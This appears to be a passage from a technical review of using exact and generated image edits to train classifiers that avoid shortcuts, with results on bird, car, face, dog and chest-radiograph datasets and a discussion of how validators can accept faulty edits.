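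A single false accept can be enough to make a classifier rely on the watermark if training continues until the classifier fits every image. Suppose the watermark is uncovered and matches the label in every training image. A false accept then shows a landbird with the label "waterbird" and a waterbird's watermark. Only the watermark now matches every label, so a classifier that must fit them all can end up relying on it alone. In Alavi's simulation with 1,000 images, one false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights raised the tolerance to 5 false accepts, and a stronger penalty raised it to 30.

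### Exact and generated edits

Most of these experiments used exact edits, which were possible only because the program had built the images from separate layers. Alavi also tried generated edits, using a method that looks for shortcuts in the classifier's mistakes. A vision-language model describes images the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, and images it gets right with high confidence. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "waterfront scenes". An editor then adds or removes the feature, and the method keeps a hypothesis only if these edits move the classifier's scores more than control edits do.

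With exact edits, the language model only has to match each hypothesis to one of the benchmark's own operations. The last column below shows the best of several methods that require someone to record the shortcuts in each image. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Collection | Shortcuts | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits | Best with recorded shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
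| Birds with watermarks | Background, watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | Background, nearby object | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 44.8% | Not available | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, easier split | Location | 55.1% | Not available | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, harder split | Location | 34.1% | Not available | 46.5% | 44.1% |

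Spawrious is a collection of dog pictures sorted by breed. Ordinary training does far better on Waterbirds in Alavi's experiments than the 32.2% that Li, Kumar and Pathak reported, probably because Alavi started from networks already trained on ImageNet.

Training on generated edits beats ordinary training in five of the six rows, but where exact edits exist, it scores 13 to 22 points lower than training on those. On the bird images, none of the generated edits changed the watermark, because the editors could not reliably add or remove one. On UrbanCars, the result ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% between runs.

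CelebA is the dataset where the method fails. The classifier has to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the collection, so the useful edit would change a person's apparent gender and leave the hair alone. In one run, a second model judged that 11 of 33 such edits had changed the hair or the person, and the method dropped the edit. It kept only "beard" and a sports-stadium background, and accuracy fell to 35.0%. The other two runs kept no edits, so the classifier did not change. As with the lipstick detector, the feature to vary is closely related to the feature to preserve.

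The language model can also misjudge what is relevant. Alavi asked it to separate properties of the object from those of its context, because only the context may vary. On CelebA, it classed a difference in blond hair as context, although blond hair was the label. If an editor had acted on that, every successful edit would have changed the correct label and so been a false accept.

As with the coloured digits, data alone cannot correct such a mistake. Suppose two people disagree about which of two clues is the core one. Alavi proves that, on images where the clues conflict, a classifier that is 90% accurate by one person's view is 10% accurate by the other's.

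### Accepted edits that went wrong

In a pilot, Alavi compared three editing methods on 200 validation images from each collection. The first used InstructPix2Pix, which redraws the whole picture. On the three bird and car collections, it redrew the object in 75% to 81% of edits. The validator, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, rejected many of these, but InstructPix2Pix had still altered the object in 38.5%, 63.7% and 81.4% of the edits the validator accepted.

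These figures come from a rule about how many of the object's pixels changed, so they are not false-accept rates; a redrawn gull may still be recognizable as a gull. Two other models, used to check the object's identity, flagged about half of the edits in which InstructPix2Pix had redrawn it. Counting only those edits would still leave a rate far above the 3% tolerance for the birds.

*Inpainting* redraws only the pixels outside the object's outline. In the pilot, every edit left the object intact by the pixel rule, but the validator often accepted edits that had not worked. On Waterbirds it accepted 88% of edits, and about 47% of those had not changed the background to the intended type. In the later tests, only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the background's type. Some of the accepted edits had another purpose, such as adding a sailboat, so the true success rate is somewhat higher.

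An edit that fails cannot teach the classifier a wrong label, but it leaves the shortcut in place. It may also lower the rate of false accepts the classifier can tolerate elsewhere. In Alavi's simulation of a case with three of five shortcuts covered, the classifier tolerated 24% false accepts when every training image was edited and 6% when only half were.

A validator can also rely on the same shortcuts as the classifier. Alavi tried CLIP as the validator, but its own worst-group accuracy on the birds with watermarks was only 73.6%. When a network searched for edits that would change the classifier's answer, it learned to paint over the object. CLIP accepted 92% of the bird edits that had altered the object, and 79% of the cat and dog edits.

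### Newer editors

InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which did the inpainting, are old by 2026 standards. *PaintBench* (2026), which tests editors on precise changes, includes InstructPix2Pix as an older baseline with 1 billion parameters. It also tests FLUX.2, which has 32 billion, and Qwen-Image-Edit, which has 20 billion. A better editor may therefore remove much of the gap between exact and generated edits, and Alavi also names the editor as the bottleneck.

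Recent tests only partly support this. *PaintBench* tests 11 editors, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, and concludes that even the leading models fail at precise edits. It also describes a "pervasive over-editing tendency", meaning that the models change more than the instruction asks for, which is the fault most likely to cause false accepts.

Some editors preserve the original image much better than others. In *MIEScore* (2026), people rated 12 editors on how well they preserved the original picture's attributes, and GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Wan2.7-Image were the most stable. In *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026), which tested edits to satellite images, the GPT and Gemini editors kept roads, trees and nearby buildings relatively well. Qwen's editor more often shifted boundaries slightly or produced a mismatched background, and Grok's often rebuilt the whole image. Most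 editors had more trouble with changes over time, such as new construction, than with instructions to only rearrange objects.

None of these ratings measures how often a classifier's label stays the same after an edit. *GEditBench v2* (2026) comes closer, because it has a model compare two edited versions, looking only at the regions that the instruction should not affect, and choose the one with fewer unintended changes. These choices rank the editors, but the classifier's label may still have changed on the chosen image. Repeating Alavi's experiment with a 2026 editor and counting how often the label changes would test the reply directly.

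### Checking each edit

Breaking the validator's task into small questions makes it easier. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used FLUX Kontext, a 2025 image editor, to turn unsafe pictures into safe ones, for example by removing a weapon. For each edit, a language model wrote about five yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. GPT-4o answered them from the edited picture, and a single wrong answer was enough to reject the picture.

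This check rejected 72% of the edits. The researchers then inspected the rest by hand and found that 23% of those did not match the instruction, so only about 22 of every 100 attempts passed both stages. A careful automatic check can therefore let many bad edits through, although 23% is not a rate of false accepts, because these edits were supposed to change the label and some mismatches may be harmless.

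In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) used FLUX.2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) to alter objects in photographs, and checked where the pixels changed.

1. A detection model finds the object that the instruction names, and a second model traces its outline.
2. The program aligns the two images, so that a slight overall shift does not count as a change.
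3. It measures the share of changed pixels inside and outside the outline.
4. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside and less than 30% of those outside have changed.

If an edit fails, the editor gets one more try, which rescues about 20% of the failures. Ding and colleagues exclude the rest.

For a new background, a designer could reverse the rule and require a large change outside the bird and a small one inside. That would catch edits that changed nothing, which Alavi's validator missed. But it would also bring back a pixel limit for the bird, which might reject a bird correctly brightened by snow and pass one with an altered beak.

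Excluding edits can also make a classifier look better than it is. Alavi gives a bound on the error rate for edited images whose labels survived. Leaving out the allowances for sampling, it is

error on edited images ≤ error on originals + (share of accepted edits that change the answer) / (1 − δ).

A classifier can be wrong on a valid edit only if it was already wrong on the original or changed its answer. Dividing by 1 − δ allows for the case where all the changed answers came from valid edits. The bound assumes that the validator is no more likely to accept easy images than hard ones. In a simulation, Alavi made the validator reject 90% of the valid edits that changed the classifier's answer, and the bound then failed in 98% of trials.

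Manually checking a sample gives an estimate of δ, but the sample has to be large enough. Alavi's method inspects 50 accepted edits of each type and drops the type if the false-accept rate could plausibly exceed 15%. At 95% confidence, 50 edits without a mistake rule out only rates above 5.8%, which does not exclude the 5% rate that did so much damage to the bird classifier. Ruling out rates above that classifier's 3% tolerance would take 99 edits without a mistake. Alavi used known image layers or other models for these inspections, so no person confirmed the labels.

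### Chest radiographs

An edit that removes a collapsed lung from a chest radiograph is a semantic change for a classifier that detects collapsed lungs. It should be a nuisance change for one that detects an enlarged heart, provided nothing else in the picture has changed. Far fewer people can check whether the heart and the fluid around the lungs are as they were than can check whether an edited picture of a bird still shows a bird.

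In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) built an editor that inserts or removes one of six findings. It copies the original pixels outside a learned mask, so nothing there can change, but the mask may cover the wrong area. Two readers who did not know which editor had made each image assessed the results of 240 requests. An edit was valid only if it made the requested change, altered no other finding and looked realistic.

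| Editor | Valid edits | Unrequested change | Agreement between readers (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afaq and Raza's editor | 93.3% | 1.7% | 0.82 |
| RadEdit, an earlier editor for testing medical classifiers | 82.1% | 7.1% | 0.75 |

The last column gives Cohen's κ, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The readers agreed well but not completely.

Replacing such readers with a general vision-language model would be risky, because it may not notice when an edit has removed a subtle finding. The readers judged only whether each image met the request, not whether a disease would really look that way in that patient. Afaq and Raza warn that agreement with their scoring rules does not by itself establish clinical validity, and all their radiographs came from one source.
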